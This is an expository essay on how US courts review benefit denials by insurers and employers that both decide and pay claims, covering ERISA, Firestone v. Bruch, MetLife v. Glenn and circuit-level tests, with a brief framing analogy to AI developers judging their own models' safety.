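# How Courts Weigh Decisions by a Party That Also Bears Their Cost, and What This Implies for AI Developers' Safety Judgments

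## Deference, discretion and conflicts of interest in benefits law

American courts are often asked to undo a decision that someone else has made, such as an insurer's refusal of a disability claim or a government agency's grant of a permit. In many of these cases, the opposite decision would have cost the decider money. Judges have dealt with this conflict of interest since at least the nineteenth century, when it arose with trustees who stood to inherit whatever they did not pay out. Some courts treat the conflict as one consideration among others, some stop deferring to the decision or disqualify the decider, and some make the decider prove that the decision was fair. Companies that develop AI are in a comparable position, since they judge whether their own models are safe enough to release and lose revenue when the answer is no. Benefits law, which covers workplace pensions and insurance,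 is a good place to start because courts in this area often review decisions made by the party that pays the claims.

### Standards of review and the reasons for deference

A standard of review determines how closely a court examines someone else's decision. Under de novo ("anew") review, the court decides the question itself and gives the earlier decision no special weight. Under abuse-of-discretion review, which benefits courts also call arbitrary-and-capricious review, the court overturns the decision only if it was unreasonable or improperly made. Foster (2008), in *ERISA, Trust Law, and the Appropriate Standard of Review*, traced one of these names to trust law and the other to labor law, and thought the difference mostly semantic. Deference means accepting a reasonable decision even where the court might have decided differently.

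In *Conkright v. Frommert* (2010), a U.S. Supreme Court case about Xerox's pension plan, Chief Justice John Roberts collected the usual reasons for judges to let stand decisions they think are probably wrong. The people who set up an arrangement may have chosen who decides, and a court that substitutes its own view overrides that choice. Whoever they chose may also know the subject better than a judge. Full review also takes time and money, which could lead employers to offer less when benefits are voluntary.

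In *Conkright*, some Xerox employees had left in the 1980s with a lump-sum pension payment and later returned, so the plan had to subtract the old payment from their new pensions. An appeals court found the plan's first method unreasonable. The trial judge then refused to defer to the plan's second method and chose another, which treated a dollar paid in the 1980s as equal to a dollar paid about twenty years later. Even the employees' actuarial expert had testified that fairness required some adjustment for time. Another appeals court had meanwhile read the plan differently, so Xerox workers in California and New York could end up with different pensions under the same plan. The Court held that a plan administrator does not lose deference because of a single honest mistake.

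In *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008), Justice Stephen Breyer used figures to illustrate the burden that closer review could place on courts. He cited an estimate that 1.9 million people a year had health claims denied under the plans in question, compared with 257,507 civil suits of every kind filed in federal court in 2007. Most people whose claims are denied never sue, so the comparison overstates the burden, but it shows why judges worry about the volume of cases.

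A conflict of interest weakens some of these reasons more than others. Deference saves the same court time whoever made the decision. Delegation still supports some deference if the person who delegated knew about the conflict. Expertise is the weakest reason, because an insurer's skill in reading medical files leads to accurate decisions only if the insurer uses it to reach them.

### ERISA and the plan administrator

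The main federal law governing private employers' benefit plans is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA). Congress passed it partly in response to the collapse of the carmaker Studebaker's pension plan. Studebaker closed its plant in South Bend, Indiana, in 1963 and defaulted on its pension obligations. Retirees and eligible employees aged sixty and over received their full pensions, while thousands of younger workers got a fraction or nothing (Wells, 2026, *Chevron's Retirement and ERISA's Future*). ERISA set funding rules, required disclosure and gave workers a right to sue. Besides pensions, it covers health, disability, life insurance and severance plans. It does not require any employer to offer a plan, so courts keep asking whether a stricter rule would discourage employers from offering one.

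The plan administrator is the employer, insurer or board that decides claims under a plan. In deciding them it is a fiduciary, meaning someone who must put another's interests ahead of its own. ERISA requires it to act "solely in the interest of the participants and beneficiaries" (the covered workers and the people who claim through them) and to give anyone whose claim it denies a "full and fair review". A worker generally has to go through the plan's internal appeals before suing, and the court then reviews the record that process produced.

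Yet ERISA also allows the employer or insurer that pays the benefits to decide who gets them. The Department of Justice's brief in *MetLife v. Glenn* points out that this departs from ordinary trust law, which strictly limits when a trustee may have a personal interest in the outcome. Congress did not specify how closely courts should review these decisions, so the Supreme Court had to settle the question.

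### *Firestone v. Bruch*

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989) arose from a dispute over termination pay. Late in 1980 Firestone sold the five plants of its Plastics Division to Occidental Petroleum, which rehired most of the roughly 500 salaried employees in the same jobs at the same pay. Firestone had a termination pay plan for workers "released because of a reduction in work force", and six of the rehired employees claimed the money. Firestone refused, arguing that selling a going business does not reduce the work force. Firestone was the plan's only source of funding, with no separate trust fund, and was also its administrator by operation of law. Because it had not realized that ERISA applied to the plan, it had no claims procedure.

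The trial court upheld the refusal because it was not arbitrary or capricious. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that an employer paying claims out of its own funds offers no assurance of impartiality and so deserves no deference. The Supreme Court agreed that review should be de novo, but for a different reason, which shaped later cases.

Lower courts had borrowed the deferential arbitrary-and-capricious test from an older labor statute. That statute gave workers no express right to challenge a trustee's decision, and judges had used the test partly so that they could hear such cases at all. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for a unanimous Court on this point, reasoned that this justification did not apply to ERISA, which gives workers a right to sue. She relied instead on trust law, whose terms ERISA uses throughout, and treated the plan administrator like a trustee. Courts accept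 a trustee's reasonable interpretation if the trust document gives the trustee discretion, for instance to interpret unclear terms. Otherwise they interpret the document themselves, and Firestone's plan gave its administrator no such discretion.

Firestone argued that interpreting a plan is inherently discretionary, and that ERISA describes a fiduciary as someone who exercises discretion. O'Connor answered that a person is a fiduciary to the extent that he or she has discretion, so being a fiduciary does not make every act discretionary. Firestone's reading would also have left workers with less protection than they had before ERISA, when courts treated benefit claims like other contract claims. The company and its supporters warned that de novo review would bring more litigation and discourage employers from creating plans. The Court did not think this threat outweighed the reasons for de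 novo review, and it added that the parties could agree on a narrower standard.

Under *Firestone*, a court reviews a denial of benefits de novo unless the plan gives the administrator discretionary authority to decide eligibility or interpret the plan's terms. This rule applies whether or not the administrator has a conflict of interest, because the Court expressly declined to base it on concern about impartiality. But Justice O'Connor wrote that if a plan gives discretion to an administrator with a conflict of interest, the conflict "must be weighed" as a factor in deciding whether the administrator abused that discretion. This did not affect the outcome in *Firestone* because the company's plan gave it no discretion.

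### The source of the "factor" sentence

O'Connor took the word "factor" from the Restatement (Second) of Trusts, a 1959 summary of trust law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. Section 187 provides that a court will not control a trustee's use of discretion except to prevent its abuse. Comment d to that section is a list of circumstances that "may be relevant" to finding an abuse. Justice Antonin Scalia quoted it in full when he dissented in *Metropolitan Life Ins. Co. v. Glenn* (2008). In paraphrase, the circumstances are:

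1. how much discretion the terms of the trust give the trustee;
2. the purposes of the trust;
3. the nature of the power in question;
4. whether there is an outside standard for judging if the trustee acted reasonably, and how definite it is;
5. the trustee's motives for using or not using the power;
6. whether the trustee has an interest that conflicts with the beneficiaries' interests.

A comment in the Restatement lists a conflict of interest among the factors that "may be relevant" to whether a trustee abused its discretion. In *Firestone*, the Court wrote that a conflict "must be weighed", though the comment gives no instructions for weighing the factors. Scalia thought the Court had misread the comment. The comments that follow describe four ways to abuse discretion: dishonesty, an improper motive, failure to use any judgment, and a decision outside the bounds of reason. They mention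 a conflicting interest only under improper motive. On his reading, a conflict is a reason to look into motive and has no bearing on whether the decision was reasonable.

Other passages supported the Department of Justice. Section 107 of the same Restatement gives the example of a trustee who pays a beneficiary what is necessary for support and then inherits whatever is left. That trustee's conduct is "subject to careful scrutiny" even if no one has first shown a bad motive. The trustee's position is much closer to that of an insurer that keeps what it does not pay out, and the example makes Scalia's narrow reading hard to accept as a complete account of trust law.

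### Why discretionary clauses spread

*Firestone* made de novo review the default but let employers and insurers avoid it by writing a discretionary clause, a provision that gives the administrator authority to decide eligibility. One that Foster quotes from a California case reads, in part, "[w]e have discretionary authority to determine [y]our eligibility for benefits". A sentence like this is enough, although courts have found some vaguer wording insufficient.

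Discretionary clauses appeal to employers because they bring fewer lawsuits, more predictable costs and one reading of the plan across the country, advantages that the U.S. Supreme Court later listed in *Conkright*. The Department of Justice acknowledged that an employer might also reasonably give discretion to an insurer because the insurer has experience with claims and the alternatives cost more. The insurer gains because its denials become harder to overturn. Employees lose by the clause but rarely take part in negotiating the plan, which considerably weakens the argument from delegation. The person who chooses the trustee of a private trust is usually giving away his or her own money, whereas an employer chooses who will judge claims to benefits that are part of what workers receive for their labor.

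By 2008 discretionary clauses were so common that Justice Breyer, in *Glenn*, feared that de novo review of every conflicted administrator would reach "the lion's share" of claim denials. Since the early 2000s, several states have barred these clauses from insurance policies. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners supports the bans, arguing that self-interested decisions can make coverage illusory.

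### Structural conflict and proven bias

A structural conflict of interest comes from the decider's position. An insurer that both decides and pays claims has one even when it decides correctly. Proven bias requires evidence that the interest affected decisions. Roberts, in a separate opinion in *Glenn*, gave examples of such evidence. A hypothetical plan might pay administrators a bonus for denying every tenth claimant. In a real case from 1997, the insurer Aetna had based claims reviewers' bonuses partly on "claims savings". A pattern of unreasonable denials, which a Massachusetts court found at First Unum in 2004, could also be evidence.

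Firestone's refusal to pay severance shows that a structural conflict of interest proves little by itself. The company saved money by refusing, but its reading of the plan was plausible, since most of the employees had kept their jobs and salaries, and someone with nothing to gain might have read the plan the same way.

Bias is hard to prove. A claimant can show a structural conflict from the plan document, but evidence about bonuses or claims targets is in the insurer's files. Some bias also leaves no evidence, because people can favor their own side without realizing it. Courts would therefore miss much of the bias that exists if they ignored conflicts until claimants proved it. But treating every structural conflict as bias would overturn honest decisions and undo the discretion that plans are allowed to grant.

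### One claim under two standards

A hypothetical case shows the effect of the standard of review. Ruth Delaney, 52, worked as a dispatcher until a spinal condition forced her to stop. Her employer's disability plan pays $3,000 a month until she turns 65, as long as she cannot do any job for which she is reasonably qualified. The same insurer decides and pays claims, and after two years it stops her payments. If that decision stands, the insurer saves up to $468,000 over the remaining thirteen years.

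A claimant's surgeon, who has examined her nine times, writes that she cannot sit for more than half an hour at a stretch or work full time. A physical therapist tests her and finds that she can sit for six hours a day if she can stand up when she needs to. The insurer's doctor reads her file without examining her and concludes she can do desk work with breaks. A job specialist names three suitable jobs nearby. In its denial letter, the insurer discusses the surgeon's opinion and explains that it found the therapist's test more reliable.

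Under de novo review, the judge asks whether Delaney has shown that she is more likely than not unable to work. Delaney wins if the judge finds the surgeon more convincing because nine examinations reveal more than one test about whether she can work a full week. The judge gives the insurer's conclusion no special weight, so the insurer's conflict of interest matters only as a possible reason to doubt the evidence it commissioned.

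If the plan has a discretionary clause, the judge asks whether a reasonable administrator could have reached this decision on this file. A test, a doctor's report and a list of jobs support the denial, and the insurer considered the contrary evidence. The same judge, still believing Delaney is disabled, could well uphold the denial. Similarly, in *Hillery v. Metropolitan Life*, a 2006 case that Foster describes, MetLife had paid benefits to an employee with lupus for eleven years before it stopped. Her medical experts said she could not return to work and MetLife's said she could, and two courts upheld MetLife's decision to end the benefits.

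The U.S. Supreme Court stressed in *Conkright* that deference has limits. Had the insurer ignored the surgeon's letters, or kept them from its own doctor, Delaney might have won under either standard. On the actual file, the $468,000 could make the difference, since *Firestone* requires the judge to weigh the conflict before upholding the denial. O'Connor did not say how much the conflict should count when nothing in the file shows that it influenced anyone.

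## The Supreme Court's rule for an insurer that decides the claims it pays

Nineteen years after *Firestone*, the U.S. Supreme Court returned to the question O'Connor had left open in *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008). The insurer MetLife had stopped disability payments to a department store manager with heart disease. All nine justices agreed that MetLife had a conflict of interest because it both decided claims and paid them. They disagreed about what a judge should do about the conflict, and wrote four opinions.

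### Wanda Glenn's claim

Wanda Glenn worked for the retailer Sears from 1986 until April 2000, and by the end she was a sales manager supervising 20 to 30 people. Her cardiologist, Rajendera Patel, had diagnosed severe dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease in which the heart muscle enlarges and pumps poorly. He wrote that she could not return to any job involving significant physical or psychological stress. MetLife both administered and insured Sears's disability plan, which had a discretionary clause.

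For the first 24 months, the plan covered employees who could not do their own jobs. After that, it covered only those who could not do any job for which they were reasonably qualified. MetLife accepted that Glenn met the first test and paid her. It also sent her to a law firm to help her claim Social Security disability benefits, which MetLife could subtract from its own payments. In April 2002 a Social Security judge found that she could not do any job that existed in significant numbers in the national economy, and the agency awarded her permanent benefits backdated to April 2000. Three-quarters of the back payment went to MetLife and the rest to the lawyers.

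MetLife then applied the plan's second test, which closely resembled the one Social Security had just used, but reached the opposite conclusion. It decided that Glenn could do full-time sedentary work and ended her benefits in September 2002. Her lawyers calculated that this would save the company $180,000 by the time she retired, according to Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Weighs Insurer's Conflict of Interest in Claim Denial* (2008).

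Some of the medical file supported MetLife's denial. Judge Martha Craig Daughtrey reviewed the file document by document in the federal appeals court's opinion, *Glenn v. Metlife* (2006). In March 2002 Patel had ticked "yes" on a MetLife form asking whether Glenn could work in a "sedentary physical exertion level occupation". On a June form he gave similar answers but added that she should have no emotional stress. In a July letter he wrote that she should not be forced back even to sedentary work, because stress at work made her heart condition worse. MetLife's denial letter in August relied on the March form and left out the July letter.

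Glenn appealed within the company. Patel wrote again in February 2003 that, whatever his forms said, he had never thought she could return to full-time work. MetLife sent her file to an outside physician, Chandrakant Pujara, who did not examine her. He suggested that she try a sedentary job "at least on a trial basis", and thought permanent disability could be considered if the stress was too much. MetLife cited his report in its final denial that May. As the Department of Justice noted in its brief, MetLife later conceded that Glenn would have had no chance of getting benefits under the plan if she had taken such a trial job with another employer.

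A trial judge upheld the denial. The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and nearby states, reversed it in 2006 and ordered MetLife to resume payments from the date it had stopped them. The court applied deferential review, as the discretionary clause required. Justice Breyer later listed the five circumstances on which it had relied:

1. MetLife had a conflict of interest.
2. It did not reconcile its finding that Glenn could work with Social Security's finding that she could not.
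3. It emphasized one report from Patel suggesting that she could work, at the expense of his more detailed reports saying that she could not.
4. It did not give all of Patel's reports to the experts it had hired.
5. It did not take account of evidence that stress aggravated her condition.

The trial judge had counted it in MetLife's favor that the judge who awarded the Social Security benefits had not seen the March form. Daughtrey thought Patel's later explanation undercut this point, and she saw no sign that the government had ever stopped paying. She did not treat the agency's finding as binding, but she faulted MetLife for not even discussing a finding it had profited from. She drew on a 1998 opinion in which another appeals court had criticized MetLife for the same conduct. There too, MetLife had supported a worker's claim of total disability to reduce its own payments and then, to reduce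 them further, denied that she was disabled.

### Why deciding and paying is a conflict

MetLife both evaluated claims and paid them, and it wanted courts to disregard this dual role unless a claimant could show that it had affected the decision. Its lawyer, Amy Posner, called the conflict only "potential" until a claimant showed this. In the Supreme Court's transcript of the argument, *Metropolitan Life Insurance Company v. Wanda Glenn* (2008), Justice Scalia answers that a fiduciary with two loyalties has a conflict whether or not he lets it distort his judgment. The Court agreed, holding that this dual role creates the kind of conflict that judges must weigh under *Firestone*.

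Breyer began with employers that pay benefits out of their own funds. Such an employer keeps every dollar it does not pay out, so its duty to workers may favor granting a borderline claim while its finances favor refusing it. MetLife replied that an employer who sets up a plan this way knows about the conflict and approves it. Breyer answered with a rule from trust law. The person who sets up a trust may appoint a trustee with a conflicting interest, but a judge reviewing that trustee's decisions still takes the interest into account. The employer's consent is therefore why MetLife may decide claims, but it does not determine how closely a court should review those decisions.

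MetLife also warned that the Sixth Circuit's approach would encourage people with dubious claims to sue, which would raise the cost of benefit plans. Breyer saw no reason, "empirical or otherwise", to think the ruling would seriously discourage employers from offering plans, and he thought Congress's wish to protect employees outweighed the concern. The Department of Justice had pointed out that MetLife's prediction lacked empirical support, but Breyer cited no figures for his own prediction either.

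An insurance company is a harder case than an employer. One of MetLife's arguments, as Breyer described it, was that an insurer charges a price that already allows for the claims it expects to pay, so any single payment comes less directly out of its own pocket. But as Glenn's lawyer, Joshua Rosenkranz, told the justices, insurers make their money on the difference between premiums and payouts. Once the premium is fixed, each claim the insurer refuses widens that difference. MetLife's argument is stronger over several years, since an insurer that pays more claims can raise its prices. It still has to compete with cheaper insurers, though, which gives it a reason to refuse close claims.

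The other argument was market discipline. An insurer known for wrongly refusing claims may lose customers and attract regulators, so it has its own reasons to decide accurately. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, supported MetLife on this ground in *Metropolitan Life Insurance Company et al v Glenn*. If accurate claims handling is part of what an insurer sells, its temptation to cut corners looks much like that of a manufacturer who could earn more in the short run by using poor steel. Breyer had put a similar comparison to Rosenkranz, asking about a carmaker that produces shoddy cars and a bank that profits from trust money held in its own accounts.

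Breyer conceded that insurers differ from employers in these ways, but gave three reasons to find a conflict anyway. An employer that chooses an insurer buys coverage for other people, and may care more about low rates than about accurate decisions. ERISA also holds administrators to a higher standard than the market does, since it requires them to act solely in the interest of workers and lets workers challenge individual denials in court. And if market pressure or anything else makes a particular insurer's conflict less serious, a judge can give the conflict less weight in that case.

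The Department of Justice added that employees seldom know how often an insurer denies claims, partly because many people claim only after they have left their jobs. A company that buys poor steel can find out and change suppliers, but Glenn did not choose MetLife, learned how it handled disputed claims only when she needed the money, and could hardly have bought a new disability policy with her heart condition. Market discipline therefore depends on employers, who may hear complaints from their staff and can switch insurers. It probably restrains flagrant abuse better than it protects people with close claims, because an employer can rarely tell whether the denial of a close claim was wrong.

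MetLife and its supporters also argued that one claim barely affects a large insurer's finances, and that the employees who decide claims have no personal stake in them. But an insurer's profit depends on its claims in total, and its employees are unlikely to forget what is good for the company. Rosenkranz illustrated the incentive by noting that MetLife paid about $14 billion a year in ERISA claims, so wrongly refusing one claim in a hundred would save it $140 million. This figure doesn't measure how often MetLife wrongly refused claims.

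### Why review stays deferential

Breyer next addressed how a judge should take the conflict into account, in the part of his opinion that Chief Justice Roberts did not join. He declined to replace deferential review with de novo review, because trust law still defers to a trustee with a conflict. It does require the judge to consider the conflict in deciding whether the trustee abused his discretion. Breyer also thought Congress would have said so if it had wanted de novo review of most denials.

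Breyer also rejected any special burden of proof. Under such a rule, an insurer with a conflict would have to show that its own interest had not influenced the decision. He thought benefit decisions and conflicts were too varied for one procedure, and feared that extra steps would add cost to a process that many claimants already could not afford. The Department of Justice had argued that a dispute over the insurer's bias would distract the court from the main question of whether the denial was reasonable.

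The majority instead adopted what Breyer called the combination-of-factors method, in which the judge weighs the conflict together with everything else that bears on whether the administrator abused its discretion. Any one factor can be a "tiebreaker" if the others are nearly even, and the more important that factor is, the less even the others need to be. The conflict may matter a great deal if the insurer has a history of biased decisions, as one large insurer did. Its importance may shrink "perhaps to the vanishing point" if the insurer has separated its claims staff from its finance staff, or penalizes inaccurate decisions whichever side they favor.

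Glenn's own case illustrated the method. The Sixth Circuit had given the conflict some weight but, as Breyer read its opinion, would not have reversed on that ground alone. MetLife's handling of Social Security mattered more. The insurer had encouraged Glenn to seek a finding from the agency and then ignored it, which suggested a poor decision process. This also suggested that the conflict was having an effect, because each of MetLife's inconsistent positions had saved it money. Under this method, a conflict and the other evidence can each increase the weight of the other.

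### Tiebreaking and weighing

At the argument, Justice David Souter had distinguished two ways of using a conflict. A judge could weigh it with everything else from the start, or weigh the rest first and turn to the conflict only if the result was about even. Scalia explained that the choice mattered because a judge who weighs the conflict from the start needs to know how much weight to give it, whereas in a true tie any weight at all decides the case. The government's lawyer, Nicole Saharsky, preferred the first approach. She told the justices that the conflict would make a difference only in close cases, and she would not put a percentage on it.

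Breyer's opinion uses the word "tiebreaker" but describes something closer to weighing. Suppose a judge could score how strongly everything except the conflict supports the insurer, with zero meaning an even balance. Under a pure tiebreaker rule, the conflict matters only when the score is zero. Under Breyer's rule, the insurer loses whenever the score is lower than the weight of the conflict. That weight varies by case, from almost nothing to enough to overcome clear support for the insurer.

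An insurer's conflict of interest matters when its decision is near the edge of the range of reasonable decisions. Under deferential review, an evenly balanced medical file usually makes either answer reasonable. If the evidence for and against disability is equal and the insurer handled the claim properly, its decision is at the center of that range, and the conflict should not overturn it. Rosenkranz accepted this even though it hurt some claimants. When a decision is near the edge, a judge would accept it from a neutral administrator but may suspect that a conflicted one reached it out of self-interest.

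In the hypothetical case of Ruth Delaney, the insurer had evidence for its denial and explained why it had discounted her surgeon's opinion. The denial is some way inside the range, so the insurer's $468,000 stake would probably not be enough for a court to reverse it under *Glenn*. If the insurer had a history of cutting off people with back injuries, the same conflict could well decide the case. At the argument, Justice Samuel Alito asked how a court would know how far inside the boundary to look, and whether the line might fall at 90, 80 or 70 percent of the way out. Rosenkranz agreed that the line would vary with the facts and said the Court could not calibrate it.

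### Roberts: evidence that the conflict mattered

Chief Justice Roberts agreed that MetLife had a conflict and that Glenn should win, but he would have counted the conflict only where evidence showed that it had motivated or affected the denial. Otherwise, he argued, judges could use the mere existence of a conflict to justify closer scrutiny in most ERISA cases, and the discretion that employers had given administrators would mean little. He found no such evidence in Glenn's case, but he concluded that MetLife had abused its discretion by failing to consider relevant expert evidence. He saw "no logical reason" to give that failure extra weight because of the conflict.

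Roberts also had a more innocent explanation of the Social Security episode. The plan required MetLife to help employees apply, and to subtract an estimate of the benefits whether or not the employee received them, so an administrator with nothing to gain would have had to do the same. This weakens the suspicion that MetLife sent Glenn to Social Security as part of a scheme, and it is a reason to be careful with the majority's account. But the plan's terms do not explain why MetLife took part of the award and never addressed the finding behind it. Roberts considered that omission a serious error, but one that could occur without an improper motive.

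Under Roberts's test, claimants would have difficulty proving that a conflict affected a particular denial. At the argument, Justice John Paul Stevens asked MetLife's lawyer how a claimant would show this. She pointed to files in which little or no evidence supported the insurer. Stevens replied that a claimant with a case that strong would not need the conflict. Alito added that claimants would need extensive discovery, the pretrial exchange of evidence, into matters such as which claims staff MetLife promoted. So the conflict would count mostly where claimants could win without it, unless courts opened insurers' internal records far more widely than usual. The majority's rule avoids that problem, but it sometimes penalizes an insurer whose conflict had no effect.

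### Scalia: reasonable whoever decides

Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented, calling the majority's method "nothing but de novo review in sheep's clothing". He read the Restatement to mean that the conflict mattered only to whether the administrator had acted from an improper motive. He saw no evidence of such a motive and would have sent the case back for the appeals court to decide, without considering the conflict, whether the denial was reasonable.

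Scalia's main argument, which did not rely on the Restatement, was that a decision's reasonableness does not depend on who makes it. A decision is reasonable if someone acting in the beneficiary's best interest might have made it. If a conflict of interest changed that test, a neutral trustee could choose either of two reasonable courses, but a conflicted trustee would have to choose the one that looked less selfish, even if he believed the other was better for the beneficiary. Scalia also denied that reasonableness comes in degrees, so a court could not treat a "less reasonable" choice as a sign of bias. If anything, he wrote, a court should presume that a conflicted fiduciary who made an informed, reasonable decision had suppressed his own interest.

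Even if every decision is either reasonable or unreasonable, a judge who is unsure which it is may sensibly consider whether the decider stood to gain. The larger problem with Scalia's argument is that it assumes a fixed body of evidence. A neutral administrator and a conflicted one should get the same answer on identical files, but in a benefits case the administrator puts together much of the file.

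MetLife wrote the form on which Patel ticked "yes", and the question concerned physical exertion, although his main worry was stress. The plan allowed MetLife to have its own doctors examine Glenn, but it chose a review of her records instead and selected the records itself. Daughtrey found no indication that Pujara had received Patel's letters of July 2002 and February 2003, although he did have the June 2002 form and relied on it when he suggested a trial job. So the outside opinion that made the denial look reasonable came from a doctor who apparently had not seen the strongest evidence against it. The omission matters less for the other expert, a specialist who listed suitable jobs in July 2002, long before Patel's second letter. Daughtrey did not blame MetLife for relying at first on the March form.

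Scalia has a fair reply to this, since one abuse of discretion he recognized is a failure to use judgment, as when a trustee acts without inquiring into the relevant circumstances. A court could reverse MetLife's denial on that ground without mentioning the conflict, and Roberts voted for Glenn for much the same reason. But the court could see the failure only because Glenn's doctor had sent the letters to MetLife, which put them in the file for the judges to compare with what Pujara had reviewed.

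Other choices leave a court nothing to compare. An insurer can hire a consultant who tends to agree with it, decline to order an examination that might favor the claimant, or word a question narrowly. Each choice may be defensible alone, and Daughtrey accepted that reviewing the records without an examination did not by itself make MetLife's denial arbitrary. After several such choices, the file may support a denial that a neutral inquiry would not have supported. A judge who asks only whether the decision was reasonable on that file accepts the conflicted party's selection of evidence. Judges therefore have good reason to consider the conflict when deciding how far to trust the file, even if Scalia is right that the final decision is either reasonable or not.

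Claimants also shape the record through the evidence they submit, and courts recognize that a treating doctor may favor a patient in a close case. Patel's letter of February 2003 contradicted the plain meaning of a form he had signed, and he wrote it when his patient's income depended on it. Daughtrey answered that Patel had been describing the effect of stress since April 2000, before Glenn applied for benefits. She also wrote only that the experts had "apparently" not received full information, which leaves room for an ordinary mistake. The Supreme Court's majority treated this failure to inform the experts as established and listed it among its "serious concerns", without asking whether it was deliberate.

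### Kennedy: no chance to show safeguards

Justice Anthony Kennedy accepted the majority's method but objected to how the Court had applied it. He thought the most important part of the new rule was that an insurer could reduce the weight of its conflict by taking steps against bias. At the argument, he had pressed all three lawyers about "firewalls" between an insurer's claims staff and those responsible for its profits. MetLife's lawyer had said that the company had no obligation to prove it had any. The majority then observed that the record contained little about MetLife's efforts to ensure accuracy, and ruled against the company.

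Kennedy thought this unfair, because until that day no insurer had notice that such evidence would matter. He wanted the case sent back so that the Sixth Circuit could consider MetLife's safeguards. He also saw that the opinion could be read in two ways. If the conflict contributed substantially to the result, MetLife should have had a chance to reduce the conflict's weight. If MetLife's conduct was so bad that it would have lost without any conflict, the Court's long discussion of conflicts was unnecessary.

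A second hearing would probably not have changed the result, since the Sixth Circuit had relied mainly on the other four circumstances and Roberts would have ruled for Glenn on those alone. Kennedy's complaint matters more for later cases. The Court said that it was creating no special burden of proof, but in practice an insurer must produce evidence of safeguards to have its conflict given less weight. The Department of Justice had expected this, suggesting that administrators facing closer scrutiny "might find it advisable" to show that they used truly independent medical examiners or gave their reviewers no incentive to deny claims.

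### What the majority left open

Breyer acknowledged that his opinion "does not consist of a detailed set of instructions". He defended the lack of detail by citing *Universal Camera*, a case on reviewing agencies' factual findings, where the Court had warned that formulas could misrepresent how judges actually decide. Roberts called the acknowledgment "a triumph of understatement". Scalia objected that if every case is unique, no administrator can predict how a court will treat its decisions.

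The law professor Beverly Cohen went further in *Divided Loyalties* (2009), arguing that review under *Glenn* is almost indistinguishable from de novo review. Since judges decide how much weight the conflict gets, they can overturn any decision by saying the conflict deserved more. She is right that nothing in the opinion prevents this. But a judge who follows the opinion has to base the weight on something, such as a history of bias or a lack of safeguards, and has to uphold a decision that the other factors clearly support. De novo review requires neither. The difference depends on judges' willingness to defer, which an appeals court can check only loosely because the Supreme Court has fixed no weight.

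The majority said that a conflict matters most when the insurer has a history of bias and least when it has effective safeguards, but said little about cases in between. In many cases, including Glenn's, the file has no evidence of either. The Court accepted the Sixth Circuit's decision to give the conflict weight "to some degree" in Glenn's case, but did not say how much weight a conflict should start with when such evidence is missing. An insurer that has given no evidence of safeguards may have none, or may have good ones that no one asked about.

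Courts generally review the file from the insurer's internal process, which covers one person's claim. Evidence of past denials, or of how the company pays and supervises its reviewers, is usually somewhere else. Some appeals courts had refused to look beyond the file if the only reason was that the insurer both decided and paid claims, because that arrangement was so common. The majority made an insurer's history and safeguards relevant but declined to create special evidentiary rules. That left lower courts to decide whether a claimant could demand this information, most of which only the insurer has.

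## What makes courts give the conflict more or less weight

Each federal appeals court, or circuit, sets the rules for trial courts in a group of states. Between *Firestone* and *Glenn*, the circuits developed their own ways of weighing a conflict of interest. Several changed the standard of review itself when a plan administrator had a conflict, going further than *Glenn* later did.

### The sliding scale and its end

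Maria Pinto, an accounting clerk with a heart condition, received disability benefits from the insurer Reliance Standard until November 1993. The insurer stopped paying after Social Security turned down her separate claim, and its letter followed the wording of that refusal. Three months later Social Security reversed its decision and found her too disabled to work, but Reliance Standard did not change its own. Her doctor had written that she needed a "sedentary life style", which the insurer apparently took to mean she could do sedentary work.

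In *Pinto v. Reliance Standard Life Insurance Company* (2000), the Third Circuit reviewed a trial court's decision upholding an insurer's denial of disability benefits. Chief Judge Edward Becker wrote that the insurer would probably win under ordinary deferential review, because two doctors had concluded that Pinto was not totally disabled. Pinto would probably win under de novo review, which gives the insurer no deference, because her longtime cardiologist and another heart specialist thought she was totally disabled. The court adopted a "sliding scale", on which an administrator receives less deference the more serious its conflict is. Because of Reliance Standard's conflict, the judges examined how it had reached its decision, found several signs of bias, and sent the case back instead of upholding the denial.

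Becker's scale included factors such as whether the insurer could reprice its contract each year or charge the employer more after large payouts. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, instead required a conflicted insurer to prove that self-interest had not tainted a decision the court thought wrong. The Second Circuit dropped deference altogether, but only if the claimant proved that the conflict had influenced the decision. Becker admitted that a "heightened" form of deferential review was "intellectually unsatisfying", but he saw no better way to follow *Firestone*.

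The Third Circuit abandoned its sliding scale after *Glenn*, in *Estate of Kevin Schwing v. The Lilly Health Plan* (2009). The drug company Eli Lilly had dismissed a salesman, Kevin Schwing, for falsifying call data and then refused him severance pay. The court held that judges should apply the same deferential standard in every such case and weigh the conflict when applying it. The evidence of Schwing's misconduct was so strong that the conflict could not have changed the outcome. The Fourth, Eighth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits had also given up their heightened standards, while the Tenth Circuit kept its sliding scale, which it thought was consistent with *Glenn*.

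Under a sliding scale, the conflict affects how closely the judge examines everything else. Under *Glenn*, it is one of the things the judge examines. The distinction has mattered less in the Third Circuit than one might expect, because judges there still treat the conduct that worried Becker as a sign of bias.

### The Eleventh Circuit's six steps

The Eleventh Circuit changed course more sharply. After *Glenn* it moved the burden of proof from the insurer to the claimant. It also kept a step-by-step test, which the Eleventh Circuit's *Blankenship v. Metropolitan Life Insurance Company* (2011) sets out. In paraphrase, the court must:

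1. decide the claim de novo, and uphold the denial if it agrees with it;
2. if it disagrees, check whether the plan gave the administrator discretion, and reverse if it did not;
3. if the administrator had discretion, ask whether reasonable grounds supported the denial;
4. reverse if there were none, and otherwise check for a conflict of interest;
5. uphold the denial if there was no conflict;
6. if there was one, weigh it as a factor in deciding whether the denial was arbitrary and capricious.

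The weight a conflict gets depends partly on when the judge considers it. Under *Glenn*, a judge considers the conflict while deciding whether a denial was reasonable. In the Eleventh Circuit, the judge reaches the conflict only after finding reasonable grounds for the denial, so the conflict has to justify overturning a decision that has already passed the main test. Ruth Delaney, the dispatcher in the earlier hypothetical, would get as far as the sixth step, where a judge who thought her disabled would still need some further reason to distrust the insurer.

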